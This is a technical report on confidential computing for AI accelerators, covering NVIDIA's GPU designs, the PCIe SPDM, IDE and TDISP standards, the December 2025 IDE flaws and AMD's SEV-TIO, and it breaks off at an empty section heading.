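# Confidential computing on AMD Instinct, Intel Gaudi, Google TPU and AWS Trainium

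## What does a trusted boundary around an AI workload protect, and how has NVIDIA built one?

Confidential computing is a set of hardware techniques for running a program on someone else's computer without letting the computer's owner read or alter the program's data. The hardware sets aside an isolated area, the trusted execution environment (TEE), and signs a statement of what is running inside it. A remote customer can check that statement before sending secret data. Processor makers first built this for ordinary server chips. In 2023, NVIDIA brought it to AI accelerators, the chips that do most of the arithmetic in neural networks, with its H100 graphics processor (GPU). AMD (Instinct), Intel (Gaudi), Google (the tensor processing unit, or TPU) and Amazon Web Services (Trainium) make competing accelerators. They have taken different approaches to protecting them, and some have made much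 more progress than others.

A company that has trained a language model may want to run it in another company's data centre. The model company owns the weights, the billions of learned numbers that make the model worth stealing. Its customers send prompts, which may contain medical records or unreleased source code. The data centre operator owns the servers, and its employees hold the administrator passwords and the keys to the building. The model company and its customers want to use these servers without revealing the weights or prompts to the operator.

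In 2026 NVIDIA announced that Apple's Private Cloud Compute, which runs Apple's server-side AI models, was expanding beyond Apple's data centres into Google Cloud, using NVIDIA GPUs with confidential computing enabled.

### Data in use and the confidential virtual machine

Disk encryption protects stored files, and TLS, the protocol behind secure websites, protects data crossing a network. Neither protects "data in use", the engineering term for data that a program is working on. A processor needs readable data to compute on, so the program decrypts its data into memory, where it stays readable until the work ends. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) lists what is exposed when a language model runs without protection: the prompt, the generated text, the weights, and the KV cache, which is the model's working record of the conversation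 so far.

On a cloud server, the hypervisor is best placed to read all this. It is the host software that starts each customer's virtual machine, gives it memory and connects it to devices, and it can normally read any page of any virtual machine's memory. Confidential computing treats the hypervisor as an adversary. This assumption covers both a dishonest operator and an intruder with stolen administrator credentials, who has the same powers.

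A confidential virtual machine prevents the hypervisor from reading its data. AMD implements this with SEV-SNP and Intel with TDX. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2025) describes the principle they share. Each protected virtual machine, or guest, gets its own temporary key. An encryption engine in the processor's memory controller uses the key to encrypt what the guest writes to memory and decrypt it when the guest reads it back. The hypervisor never holds the key, but it still decides when the guest runs and can shut it down, because confidential computing does not guarantee availability.

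The guest also has to exchange data with disks, network cards and other devices, which use direct memory access (DMA) to read and write main memory without going through the processor's cores. The hypervisor controls these devices, and someone may have tampered with them, so the processor keeps them out of the guest's private memory. The guest instead marks some of its pages as shared, which lets both the devices and the host access them. To save a file, the guest encrypts it in private memory, copies the ciphertext into a shared page and lets the disk controller fetch it from there. A shared region used this way is called a bounce buffer. This is inconvenient but tolerable for disks and networks, because the data should leave the guest encrypted anyway.

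### Root of trust and attestation

Encrypted memory is of little use if the operator can run an ordinary virtual machine and convince the model company that it is a confidential one. Attestation is designed to expose such a false claim. It relies on a root of trust, which is hardware that holds a secret key and a first piece of unchangeable code. The model company has to take this hardware on faith.

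Each NVIDIA GPU has a unique private key burned in at the factory. When the GPU starts, code in read-only memory checks NVIDIA's signature on the next piece of firmware before running it, and that firmware checks the piece after it. During this process, the chip records measurements, which are cryptographic hashes of its firmware and configuration. It derives a signing key from its burned-in secret and some of those measurements, then uses that key to sign a report of up to 64 measurement records.

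A verifier checks the report. As Gu and colleagues reconstruct the procedure for the H100, the verifier first follows a chain of five certificates from the signing key to NVIDIA's root certificate, and checks with an NVIDIA service whether NVIDIA has revoked any of them. It then fetches NVIDIA's list of correct measurements for that driver and firmware version and compares them one by one with those in the report. A single mismatch means the GPU is not in the expected state. The processor produces similar evidence for the guest.

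In the running example, the model company encrypts its weights before sending them to the data centre. The decryption key is held by a key broker, a service that the operator does not control. In NVIDIA's design, the broker releases the key into protected memory only after attestation succeeds. Attestation normally happens once, at start-up, so it doesn't delay individual requests.

A good attestation report establishes only that a genuine chip is running firmware signed by its maker, in a known configuration. It cannot establish that the firmware is free of bugs, and outsiders cannot inspect most of NVIDIA's confidential computing firmware. It also doesn't cover the model company's own software inside the guest. Because the guest has full authority to configure the GPU, an attacker who breaks into it also gets past the GPU's protection. Gu and colleagues cite a long series of published flaws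 in both SEV-SNP and TDX.

### Why a protected processor is not enough

The guest can encrypt a file before sending it to a disk, because the disk stores the data without processing it. A GPU has to multiply the weights by numbers computed from the prompt, so it needs both in readable form in its own memory. When the model company moves its work to an accelerator, most of that work happens outside the boundary drawn by SEV-SNP or TDX. Weights and prompts can then leak in four places: host memory, the link between processor and accelerator, the accelerator's own memory and controls, and the links between accelerators.

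The confidential virtual machine already protects host memory, except for whatever passes through shared pages. A bounce buffer holds ciphertext, but the metadata around it can also reveal information. Gu and colleagues dumped the shared memory through which NVIDIA's driver sends commands to an H100. The commands were encrypted, but most of the metadata was not, and in some cases it was enough to infer the type of command with high accuracy. A malicious host could also reorder, repeat or drop commands by changing the pointers that mark the next command to read. None of this exposed weights or prompts, but it did let the host see some of the GPU's activity, and the researchers recommended that NVIDIA encrypt the metadata as well.

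PCIe, the standard connection for devices inside a server, links the processor to the accelerator. Hardware engineers routinely attach analysers to it for debugging, and an attacker with access to the machine can do the same. Earlier researchers reconstructed neural networks by observing memory and PCIe traffic. The remedy is authenticated encryption, which hides the contents and attaches a tag that exposes any alteration. Each side also keeps a counter that goes into the encryption of every message, so a recorded message fails the check if someone replays it. Timing can still reveal information about the traffic. Across 4,394 driver transfers to and from the H100's control processor, Gu and colleagues found that 4,096-byte transfers took visibly longer than those of 256 bytes or less.

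The host can also access the accelerator itself, separately from the guest's data traffic. On an ordinary GPU, the host can read control registers and device memory through address windows on the PCIe bus. A server's management controller, a small separate computer that technicians use for remote repair, can reach the GPU by another route, and debugging ports and performance counters provide further access. A confidential accelerator has to close or restrict all of these routes and erase its memory before the next customer uses it.

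Gu and colleagues read every four-byte position in the register window, about 4.2 million of them. With confidential mode off, 7.94% returned values. With it on, 99.78% returned zero, 0.19% returned error codes, and only 1,042 positions (0.02%) still returned values. NVIDIA has not published what most of the registers do, so outsiders cannot tell whether those 1,042 are harmless.

*Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) reports that the H100 does not encrypt its high-bandwidth memory, the stacks that sit beside the processor in the same package. NVIDIA argues that probing inside the package is difficult and likely to destroy the chip, and its design does not promise to stop physical attacks on this memory. The same paper reports that the B100, from NVIDIA's next generation, does encrypt it, although no cloud provider offered a B100 in confidential mode when the paper was published.

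The links between accelerators matter because large models do not fit on one chip. Software splits the weights across several GPUs, which exchange intermediate results for every piece of text they generate. In NVIDIA's servers, these results travel over NVLink, a scale-up link much faster than PCIe. Anyone who can read this traffic sees numbers computed directly from the prompt and the weights, even if the other three places are well guarded.

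### NVIDIA's three generations

This report uses NVIDIA's designs as the basis for comparison because they have shipped in volume and outsiders have measured two of them. In the H100's confidential mode, one GPU serves one guest. The NVIDIA driver in the guest and the firmware on the GPU agree on session keys, and a firewall blocks the host from the protected part of GPU memory. Data passes between the guest and the GPU through a bounce buffer, encrypted at one end and decrypted at the other. For larger models, NVIDIA added Protected PCIe mode, which gives eight GPUs and four NVLink switches to a single guest but leaves NVLink traffic unencrypted. A reply in *Security issues in Protected PCIe mode*, a thread on NVIDIA's developer forum, acknowledges that a physical attacker could capture that traffic, but adds that analysers for a proprietary link may be hard to obtain. The model company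 can verify that each GPU is genuine and unrevoked, that its firmware and driver match NVIDIA's reference values, and that the switches are correctly configured, but it has no cryptographic assurance about what happens to data on the links between GPUs.

The Blackwell generation encrypts NVLink for up to eight GPUs. It also has the hardware for a faster route to main memory using TDISP, a PCIe protocol for admitting a device into a guest's trusted boundary. The GPU would read private memory directly, without a bounce buffer, while circuits at each end encrypt the link. NVIDIA advertises Blackwell as the first GPU capable of this, but its own white paper is inconsistent about whether direct access is available yet. *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) lists it as an alternative for compatible systems in one passage and places it "in the future"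 in another. Gu and colleagues found from the release notes of a later driver that Hopper and Blackwell both supported only bounce buffers, and Asad and Grunseid still found bounce buffers in use on Blackwell B200s in June 2026.

The remaining bottleneck is in software. Asad and Grunseid measured about 10 gigabytes per second between processor and GPU, because a single processor core does the encryption for each GPU and adding threads does not help. Sending the GPU one small program to run took 15.7 microseconds instead of 3.45. Well-configured inference lost only 1 to 3% of its throughput, since the weights stay on the GPU and software can bundle many small programs into one submission. Badly configured systems lost 30 to 40%, and training on eight GPUs lost 10 to 13%, all of it from encrypted traffic between GPUs. NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down* (July 2026)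 advertises 98% of unprotected performance, but its table of results for the newer B300 shows losses of 1.0% to 7.5%. On Blackwell, the model company can have NVIDIA's attestation service check the GPU's report and the processor's evidence together, and release its keys only if both pass.

Vera Rubin, the newest generation, extends the boundary to a whole rack. NVIDIA describes its NVL72 system as a single security domain of 72 Rubin GPUs, 36 Vera processors and the connections among them. Vera is NVIDIA's own processor, so one company now supplies the root of trust for both the processors and the GPUs. The two connect over a version of NVLink instead of depending on PCIe. NVIDIA says the rack is in full production. It also offers a "bare metal" form in which the model company controls the entire host. The operator then stays outside the boundary, but the model company's own host software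 and administrators are trusted, according to NVIDIA's documentation.

User verification is less settled at this scale than encryption. NVIDIA promises hardware-rooted attestation for the platform, but dozens of separate chips have to prove that they belong to the same rack. Valid reports from the chips don't prove this, because an attacker might relay a report from a genuine GPU elsewhere while the workload runs on a tampered one. Two NVIDIA engineers, Nertney and Gilson (2026), presented the company's multi-node attestation at a conference in June 2026. They said the challenges they had met included binding separate components into one trusted system to prevent such relay and substitution attacks.

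## How do SPDM, IDE and TDISP let a device join a confidential virtual machine?

NVIDIA's H100 and its driver protect their traffic with NVIDIA's own scheme. If every accelerator maker did the same, cloud operators would need different security software for each chip, and outside experts would have to examine each scheme separately. In 2022, PCI-SIG, the industry consortium that maintains PCIe, published TDISP as a common alternative. A guest can use TDISP to check any device that supports it before giving the device direct access to private memory.

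TDISP builds on two other standards. SPDM (Security Protocol and Data Model), from the standards body DMTF, identifies the device and opens an encrypted session for control messages. IDE (Integrity and Data Encryption), also from PCI-SIG, encrypts the data on the PCIe link. The IDE keys and TDISP commands travel through the SPDM session. If that session ends, the device has to treat the link as insecure and stop working for the guest.

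### SPDM: identity and a control session

SPDM is a protocol in which the TEE security manager (TSM) sends requests and the device security manager (DSM) answers them. The TSM is a trusted component on the host that the hypervisor cannot alter. The DSM is its counterpart inside the device, usually firmware.

Intel's guide for device makers (2023) describes the exchange. The two managers first agree on a protocol version and cryptographic algorithms. The TSM then fetches the device's certificates, which certify a public key. The matching private key never leaves the device. The managers next carry out a key exchange, in which the device uses its private key to prove that the certificates are its own. From then on, they encrypt and authenticate their messages with AES-256-GCM, a standard cipher. The TSM collects the device's measurements within this encrypted session.

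The hypervisor carries all these messages because it controls the mailbox through which the host and the device exchange them. The TSM composes a request and passes it to the hypervisor, which writes it into the mailbox and returns the device's response. Once the session has keys, the hypervisor can delay or drop messages but cannot read or forge them.

This set-up adds little delay. In *Benchmarking the Security Protocol and Data Model (SPDM) for component authentication*, Alves, Albertini and Simplicio (2023) added SPDM to a simple simulated device and found that start-up took tens of milliseconds. They did not test a real accelerator, but a device needs only one session, however many guests share it.

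Normally, the TSM authenticates the device, but the device does not authenticate the TSM. SPDM has an option for mutual authentication, which Intel left out of its host design. According to the guide, a software TSM has no obvious place to keep a long-term signing key, so a manufacturer that wants its accelerator to verify the host has to add its own mechanism.

### IDE: encrypting the link

Data crosses PCIe in packets. Each packet has a header, which contains its destination, and usually a payload. IDE encrypts the payload with AES-GCM and attaches an authentication tag. The TSM sends the keys to the device through the SPDM session and loads matching keys into the root port, the processor's end of the PCIe connection. It then signals both ends to start using them. The hypervisor never has access to the keys.

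Servers with many accelerators often have PCIe switches between the processor and the devices. IDE offers two kinds of encrypted stream. A link stream covers a single hop, so each switch decrypts the traffic before sending it on. A selective stream stays encrypted from the root port to the device, and TDISP requires devices to support selective streams. AMD (2023), in a white paper on trusted devices, notes that only the root port and the device hold the keys. A switch, or an interposer (a probe that an attacker inserts into the link), receives the payload only as ciphertext.

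The packet header stays readable because switches need it to route the packet. An interposer can therefore record when packets pass, how large they are and which memory addresses they contain. PCIe 6.0 added an option to encrypt part of the header, which reduces what an observer can infer. Both ends must support this option, and the host described in Intel's 2023 guide does not.

IDE also protects two packet labels that TDISP uses. The T bit shows that a packet came from inside a trusted execution environment. The requester ID shows which device, or which slice of a device, sent the packet, and the host uses it to decide which memory the packet may reach. On an ordinary PCIe bus, a malicious device could send packets under another device's ID. IDE prevents this because a device without the keys cannot produce a valid authentication tag. *ACAI* (2023), a research design for attaching accelerators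 to confidential virtual machines on Arm processors, relies on IDE both to make requester IDs unforgeable and to stop physical attackers.

### TDISP: the unit that joins the guest

A device may serve several guests at once, so TDISP assigns it in units called TEE device interfaces (TDIs). A TDI can be a whole device or a "virtual function", a slice that the device presents to the host as if it were a separate device. Each TDI belongs to only one guest, though a guest may hold several. A large language model would normally occupy whole accelerators, while a smaller one might share a chip with other customers' workloads.

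The DSM isolates the TDIs on a device from one another and protects their settings. The TSM controls which guest's memory each TDI can reach. AMD and Intel build their TSMs differently, but both follow the same protocol. The hypervisor still chooses which device to offer a guest and can take the device back at any time.

According to Intel, once a guest accepts one TDI, or slice of a device, its trust boundary includes the device's entire DSM. A customer renting a quarter of an accelerator therefore depends on firmware that also manages the other three quarters, and a flaw in that firmware could expose every tenant.

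*TEE Device Interface Secure Protocol (TDISP) for PCIe and CXL* (Solomon, 2023) describes TDISP as an optional extension of PCIe that applies equally to CXL, a related standard for connecting processors, memory and accelerators. A product that supports PCIe 6.0 or 7.0 does not necessarily support TDISP.

### The four states of a TDI

Each TDI is always in one of four states, and the DSM enforces the rules for each.

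| State | Device settings | Guest's access to the TDI's protected registers and memory | TDI's access to main memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unlocked | The host can change anything | None, because no protected area exists yet | No access to private memory |
| Locked | Settings that affect security are frozen | None | None |
| Run | Settings that affect security are frozen | Yes, over the encrypted stream | Yes, including private memory that the guest has opened to it |
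| Error | The TDI must return to Unlocked before anyone can reuse it | None | None |

Suppose the data centre operator wants to attach an accelerator to the model company's guest. The operator's software first configures the device in the Unlocked state, in which an ordinary virtual machine could also use it, and then has the TSM send a lock command. The DSM clears any unfinished requests, so that nothing carries over from the unprotected period, and freezes the settings. The guest then inspects the device. If the guest accepts it, a start command moves the TDI to Run, and the accelerator can fetch the model's weights from private memory.

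The freeze covers only settings that could affect security. While the TDI is running, the host can still access the device's general configuration area and any registers the device has declared unprotected. The DSM has to detect dangerous writes. It can make a setting read-only, or it can allow the write and move the TDI to Error.

Many other events lead to Error, including a change to the TDI's requester ID, a reset of that part of the device, corrupted data that the device cannot repair, and a request to main memory that fails or never gets an answer. A failed tag check on the link makes the IDE stream insecure, which sends every TDI using the stream to Error. The end of the SPDM session has the same effect. Device makers can add their own conditions.

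A failed device is only required to stop working at once. It does not send the guest an alarm because, according to Intel's guide, an attacker on the path could block or delay the alarm, and the guest might use bad data in the meantime. A guest that reads a register on a failed device usually gets back all ones, and it can then query the TDI's state to confirm the failure. The guide advises makers to design their registers so that all ones is never a legitimate value.

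When the guest finishes or the hypervisor reclaims the device, a stop command returns the TDI to Unlocked. The device must first erase any guest data it still holds, which for an accelerator means the weights, prompts and intermediate results. A TDI in Error may erase the data immediately or wait for the stop command, but it cannot return to Unlocked until the data is gone. A full reset must also erase the link and session keys. In AMD's design, the hypervisor can remove a device without the guest's cooperation, so a crashed guest cannot hold an accelerator indefinitely.

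### Why the guest inspects a locked device

A guest controls an accelerator by writing to the device's registers, which appear to the guest as memory addresses. The hypervisor sets up two mappings that connect each address to the right register. The host's page tables translate the guest's address into a physical one, and the device's base address registers determine which physical addresses the device responds to.

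A malicious hypervisor could map the registers in the wrong order, leave gaps between them, or point some of them at another device. The guest can detect this by comparing the addresses it received with a report from the device. This check protects the guest only if the hypervisor cannot change the mapping afterwards. Otherwise, a command meant for the accelerator might reach a different register, or a device the operator controls.

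Locking the TDI before the inspection closes this gap on the device's side. If the hypervisor changes a base address register after the lock, the TDI enters the Error state and never reaches Run. The device cannot prevent changes to the host's page tables, so the processor must protect them. AMD's and Intel's host designs both have the guest approve the register mapping, then block or expose later changes to it.

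Firmware may be an exception to the freeze. Some devices can update their firmware while running, which avoids an interruption but means the firmware may no longer match what the guest checked. The lock command has a flag that forbids such updates. If the hypervisor leaves it unset, the device may accept new firmware during the guest's session. The device reports the setting to the guest, but Intel's TSM does not use this setting to judge whether a device is acceptable, so the guest has to apply its own rule, either by rejecting the device or by requesting new measurements after each update.

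### The three objects a guest checks

The certificate chain identifies the device, as it does for NVIDIA's GPUs. The guest checks the signatures and decides whether to trust the maker's root certificate. It can delegate this decision to a remote party, so the model company could have its own verifier approve the accelerators.

The certificate also helps against the relay attack that NVIDIA's engineers described. Under TDISP, the session that authenticates the device also delivers the link keys. If the hypervisor forwarded the SPDM messages to a genuine accelerator elsewhere, that accelerator would receive the keys, and the tampered one beside the processor couldn't decrypt the traffic. This argument covers only one device on one PCIe link, so it doesn't prove that the device's neighbours on a scale-up link are genuine.

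Besides firmware hashes, the device's measurement report can include configuration data, a security version number and a warning that a debugging mode is on. The guest compares the report with a reference manifest, the maker's list of correct values. A guest might refuse an accelerator whose firmware predates a known security fix, even if the maker's signature on that firmware is valid.

The interface report describes the TDI that the hypervisor is offering. It lists the TDI's register ranges and shows which ones the device protects. The guest uses this list to check the mapping, and must keep secrets out of the unprotected ranges. The report also shows whether firmware updates are possible and which optional PCIe features are active. Makers can add their own information. For example, an accelerator might list the algorithms it supports and the depth of its command queues, according to examples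 from the PCIe specification that Williams (2026) reproduces in *pci/tsm*, a message to Linux developers.

Each object provides evidence that the other two don't. An accelerator with a valid certificate may be running old firmware, and one with current firmware may have its registers mapped to the wrong place. SPDM and TDISP define how the guest obtains the evidence, but the guest's owner decides whether to trust the device.

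### What the standards leave to the maker

*SoK* (2022), a survey of trusted hardware, divides trusted input and output into two problems, securing the path to the device and protecting the data once it arrives. SPDM and IDE solve most of the path problem uniformly. TDISP sets goals for protecting data on the device and lets each maker choose how to meet them.

TDISP requires a device to keep a guest's data confidential in device memory, but makes protection against tampering optional. Intel's guide allows encryption, access controls or other mechanisms for protecting that memory. One maker might encrypt the high-bandwidth memory beside the chip, while another might only block access to it, as NVIDIA does on the H100. Both devices could support TDISP but offer different protection against someone who can probe the memory.

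The T bit shows that a packet came from a trusted environment, but nothing in the packet shows whether its destination is protected. If a device keeps protected and unprotected data in the same cache, its designers have to label each entry, or one could leak into the other. A guest cannot see from outside whether they did this correctly.

The PCIe standards also don't cover scale-up links such as NVLink. TDISP has rules for PCIe devices that exchange data directly. In the simpler arrangement, packets pass through the processor's PCIe hardware, which decrypts them from one stream and encrypts them for another. But IDE does not encrypt traffic on scale-up links, so an accelerator could pass every TDISP check and still send intermediate results to its neighbour in readable form. A customer running a model across eight chips therefore has to ask each maker what protects these links.

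SPDM specifies how a device labels and signs its measurements, but the device's maker decides which pieces of firmware to measure and which values count as correct. Intel's guide recommends that makers publish reference manifests but does not require it. Without a manifest, a guest can confirm that the device signed a set of hashes, but not that the hashes belong to good firmware. A verifier that accepts accelerators from several makers needs separate reference values and a separate policy for each maker.

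Devices that follow the same specification may still fail to work together, because so much of it is optional. In *PCI/TSM*, a message introducing shared support code, Dan Williams (2025), an Intel engineer who works on the Linux kernel, warns that each processor platform has its own kind of TSM and each device has "its own idiosyncratic behaviors" when moving between TDISP states. Intel's *TEE-IO Device Validation Utility* tests whether a device's SPDM, IDE and TDISP functions work with Intel's host hardware.

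### The IDE flaws of December 2025

On 9 December 2025 PCI-SIG disclosed three weaknesses that four Intel employees had found in the IDE specification. The rules for ordering, matching and discarding packets have gaps, so a receiver may accept a genuine packet at the wrong time or on behalf of the wrong guest. None of the weaknesses breaks the encryption. AMD's *PCIe Specification Issues* (2025) and CERT/CC's *Vulnerabilities identified in PCIe Integrity and Data Encryption (IDE) protocol specification* (2025) describe how each one works.

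In Forbidden IDE Reordering (CVE-2025-9612), a missing check at the receiving port lets an attacker on the link reorder or replay encrypted packets without detection. The receiver may then process stale data.

Completion Timeout Redirection (CVE-2025-9613) affects read requests. A PCIe device gives each read request a number, also called a tag (unrelated to the encryption tag), and uses it to recognise the reply. If no reply arrives in time, the device gives up and may reuse the number. The late reply can then match a newer request, possibly one that belongs to another guest. In its 2023 guide, Intel had already warned device makers about a similar attack on devices leaving the Error state. Intel told them either to track unanswered requests and not reuse their numbers, or to wait for the replies or reset the device.

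Delayed Posted Redirection (CVE-2025-9614) concerns writes, for which PCIe sends no reply. A write may still be in transit when the hypervisor reassigns a device from one guest to another. If the hardware does not flush these writes and change the keys properly, an old write can take effect in the new guest's context. Erasing the accelerator's memory between customers does not prevent this, because the data is still in transit.

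The vendors rate all three flaws as low severity, at 3.0 out of 10 on one version of the standard scale and 1.8 on a newer one, because an attacker needs physical or privileged access and the attack is complex. That reasoning suits an ordinary server, whose administrator is trusted anyway. The ratings are a poor guide for a customer whose main concern is the operator, because Intel (2025) describes the attacker as a privileged user of the host's system software, the kind of adversary that confidential computing is supposed to keep out. PCI-SIG acknowledged, in a statement quoted by The Hacker News (2025), that the flaws could let an adversary "breach isolation between trusted execution environments". INCIBE, Spain's national cybersecurity institute, lists higher, medium-range scores for two of the flaws, 6.5 in INCIBE's *CVE-2025-9613* (2025) and 5.1 in INCIBE's *CVE-2025-9612* (2025).

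Intel lists its Xeon 6 processors with performance cores as affected, along with the related Xeon 6700P-B and 6500P-B chips. AMD said its EPYC 9005 and EPYC Embedded 9005 processors might be affected. These chips are the host end of the link, so the flaws matter to any accelerator that relies on IDE to communicate with them. CERT/CC, which coordinated the disclosure, listed NVIDIA as not affected but gave no reason. The status of many other companies, including Google, Amazon and Arm, was still unknown on the day of publication.

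PCI-SIG drafted a change to the ordering rules for versions 6.5 and 7.1 of the PCIe specification, and makers can also apply it to PCIe 5 systems. CERT/CC told manufacturers to follow a separate correction to the PCIe 6.0 standard and advised users to install firmware updates from their suppliers. It warned that operating systems and applications may not notice an attack, because IDE works at a lower level. Intel issued guidance on each flaw. For Delayed Posted Redirection, it also recommended the first production release of TDX Connect, its host-side support for TDISP. Intel then expected that release to arrive with version 2.1 of its TDX software module. AMD was still waiting for details from PCI-SIG when it published its notice.

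The accelerator's certificates and reports describe only the device, so a customer cannot use them to confirm these host-side fixes. The evidence has to come from the host processor's attestation, and whoever verifies it needs to know which firmware versions contain the fixes.

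## How does AMD's SEV-TIO give a device access to a guest's private memory?

SEV-TIO is AMD's host-side support for TDISP, built into recent EPYC server processors. It extends SEV-SNP, which on its own blocks all devices from accessing a guest's private memory. With SEV-TIO, a guest can inspect an accelerator and then instruct the processor's security firmware to give it access to that memory. The hypervisor still finds the device, relays messages and assigns the memory, but it cannot grant access itself.

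### The ownership table

SEV-SNP records the owner of every memory page in the reverse map table (RMP). The hypervisor owns the shared pages, and each private page belongs to one guest. The processor checks the RMP when it translates software's virtual addresses into physical ones. If the hypervisor tries to write to a guest's private page, the check fails. If it reads the page, it gets only ciphertext.

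The hypervisor manages the server's memory, so it must be able to change RMP entries. It could abuse this power to swap a page that a guest is already using. Each entry therefore has a Validated bit, which the guest sets when it starts using the page and which the hypervisor cannot set. If the hypervisor changes the entry, the processor clears the bit, and the guest's next access causes an exception instead of reaching the wrong memory.

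DMA requests pass through the IOMMU, which translates the addresses that devices use. The IOMMU also checks the RMP, but under plain SEV-SNP it treats every device request as if it came from the host's software. The hypervisor configures the devices and could program one to attack a guest, so a device gets no more access than the hypervisor has. An operator can still assign an accelerator directly to a guest, but the accelerator can use only shared pages. The guest must also reach the accelerator's registers through shared memory, where the host can see every command unless the maker adds its own encryption, as NVIDIA did for the H100.

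### What SEV-TIO adds

Every EPYC chip contains the AMD Secure Processor (ASP), a small processor separate from the main cores. It manages the encryption keys of SEV-SNP guests, and in SEV-TIO it also serves as the TSM. AMD's *SEV-TIO Firmware Interface Specification* (2025), the main source on this new role, lists the commands that the hypervisor and the guest can send to the ASP.

The ASP maintains the Secure Device Table, which the hypervisor cannot write to. For each TDI, or slice of a device, the table has an entry that identifies the guest the TDI serves. When a DMA request arrives, the IOMMU uses its requester ID to find the entry, then checks the RMP as though that guest had made the request. The model company's accelerator can therefore read the private pages of the company's guest, but not those of another customer. The hypervisor still controls the host page tables that translate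 the accelerator's addresses, but if it redirects an address to a page outside the guest, the RMP check fails.

The guest supplies some of the entry's settings. One bit turns access to private memory on or off. Another setting is a boundary address. The IOMMU treats guest memory addresses below it as private and the rest as shared. *Secure VFIO, TDISP, SEV TIO* (Kardashevskiy, 2024), a Linux prototype by an AMD engineer, puts all of the guest's memory below this boundary.

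In its 2023 white paper, AMD planned finer control by letting the entry also point to page tables that the guest writes for the device. With these, the model company's guest could give the device access to only the pages that hold weights and prompts. The 2025 specification does not yet support guest page tables, but it lets the guest assign the device one of SEV-SNP's internal privilege levels, which the IOMMU applies when it checks the RMP.

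SEV-TIO also maps the device's registers into the guest's private memory so that the RMP protects them. A guest normally sets the Validated bit with a processor instruction, but that instruction fails on register pages, so the guest requests the change from the ASP instead. The ASP first compares the mapping with the device's interface report. The ASP also ties the registers to that device, so that the guest's commands travel over the correct encrypted stream.

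Guests sometimes need to send commands to the IOMMU. For example, a guest that stops sharing a page with a device has to clear the old translation from the IOMMU's cache. Normally the hypervisor intercepts such commands and passes them on, so a malicious hypervisor could drop the command and leave the device with access to the page. AMD therefore requires SEV-TIO guests to use a virtual IOMMU, a hardware interface that lets a guest send commands directly. The hypervisor could offer a fake virtual IOMMU, so AMD's white paper describes a procedure for binding the virtual IOMMU to the guest, much like the one for devices. The 2025 specification contains no command for this procedure.

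### How the hypervisor carries messages it cannot read

The hypervisor controls the accelerator's mailbox, so it carries the SPDM messages between the ASP and the accelerator. Suppose it tells the ASP to connect to an accelerator:

1. The ASP writes an SPDM request into a buffer and returns a status code meaning that it has a message to send.
2. The hypervisor copies the request into the accelerator's mailbox and collects the response.
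3. The hypervisor puts the response in another buffer and issues the same command again.
4. The ASP processes the response. If it needs to send another message, the cycle repeats.

The hypervisor does not need to understand the messages or know which commands will produce them. It can read the first messages, in which the ASP and the accelerator agree on algorithms and exchange keys, but it cannot derive the resulting secret keys from them. Every later message is encrypted, so the hypervisor cannot read it. Between calls, the ASP keeps its working data in memory borrowed from the hypervisor, and the RMP prevents the hypervisor from changing those pages.

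The guest's requests to the ASP also pass through the hypervisor. The guest and the ASP encrypt them with a shared key and number them in sequence, so the hypervisor cannot forge or replay a request to admit a device.

### Discovery, connection and binding

When the server starts, the hypervisor must enable SEV-TIO while initialising SEV-SNP. Otherwise the ASP reserves all device registers for the hypervisor, and no guest can receive a trusted device. Once SEV-TIO is enabled, the hypervisor looks for devices that advertise TDISP. It could hide a device or refuse to use it, which would deny the guest an accelerator but would not expose any of the guest's data.

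On the hypervisor's command, the ASP opens an SPDM session with the accelerator and sets up the encrypted IDE streams between the accelerator and the processor. The ASP loads the processor's copy of the keys over a separate internal channel, shown in the diagram in *SEV TIO* (Kardashevskiy, 2024), a set of conference slides. The host operating system never obtains the keys, according to *TDISP enablement*, a message from AMD to other Linux developers.

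A dishonest operator could plug in a counterfeit accelerator at this stage, and the ASP would connect to it. The ASP uses the public key in the device's certificate to authenticate the session but does not check who issued the certificate, so an encrypted link is no evidence that the device is genuine. AMD leaves it to each guest to check the issuer.

The hypervisor next prepares a TDI for the guest. It maps the TDI's registers into the guest's private address space and tells the ASP to bind the TDI to the guest. In AMD's 2023 white paper, the TDI stays in TDISP's Locked state while the guest inspects it. The 2025 specification also lets the hypervisor request a move through Locked to Run in a single command, before the guest has seen any evidence. Even then, the IOMMU rejects the device's requests for private memory until the guest permits them, and the guest cannot use the TDI's registers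 until it has validated them.

The hypervisor also chooses some of the settings that the device locks, including whether to allow firmware updates. But AMD's current specification requires it to turn off direct traffic between PCIe devices, so two accelerators serving the same guest cannot use TDISP's direct path to exchange intermediate results. They have to send the data through the processor or over a scale-up link, which TDISP does not protect.

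### What the guest checks before it admits the device

The hypervisor passes the accelerator's certificates, measurements and interface report to the guest. It could alter any of them, so the guest requests from the ASP a hash of each object as the ASP received it from the device. If the hypervisor has altered an object, its hash will not match the ASP's.

An old but genuine measurement report would pass this test. The hypervisor could have the ASP collect measurements while the accelerator runs good firmware, then load an older version with a known flaw and lock the device. The ASP therefore tells the guest whether it fetched the measurements after the lock. If it did, and the lock forbids firmware updates, the guest can conclude that the report will stay accurate while the device remains bound.

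The model company's remote verifier also needs evidence about the accelerator, but the accelerator's measurements are unsigned. The ASP does not request a signature because its encrypted session with the accelerator already proves the measurements' origin, but the verifier is outside the server and took no part in that session. AMD therefore specifies a separate report, which the ASP signs with a key it also uses for guest attestation. The report contains hashes of the accelerator's certificate, measurements and interface report, together with an identifier from the guest's own attestation report. The verifier can use this report to confirm that this accelerator is bound to this guest before the key broker releases the weights.

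If the evidence is acceptable, the guest validates the registers. The ASP checks that the hypervisor has assigned all the pages to the guest, that they are device registers, and that they match the positions in the interface report. It does not set the Validated bits if the hypervisor has put registers in the wrong order or substituted another device's. A later change to a page's RMP entry clears its Validated bit, as it would for ordinary memory.

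The guest then tells the ASP to fill in the Secure Device Table entry, which gives the accelerator access to the guest's private memory. The hypervisor might try to unbind the accelerator just before the guest sends this message and bind it again in a different configuration, so that the guest approves a configuration it never inspected. To defend against this, AMD requires the guest to request the device's hashes from the ASP before sending the message.

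With *coco/sev-guest*, a Linux driver for the guest (Kardashevskiy, 2026), the guest asks the hypervisor to bind, start, stop or unbind a device, since the hypervisor manages the hardware and could refuse anyway. The guest sends the ASP encrypted requests to validate the device's registers or give the device access to memory.

### Use, unbinding and reclaim

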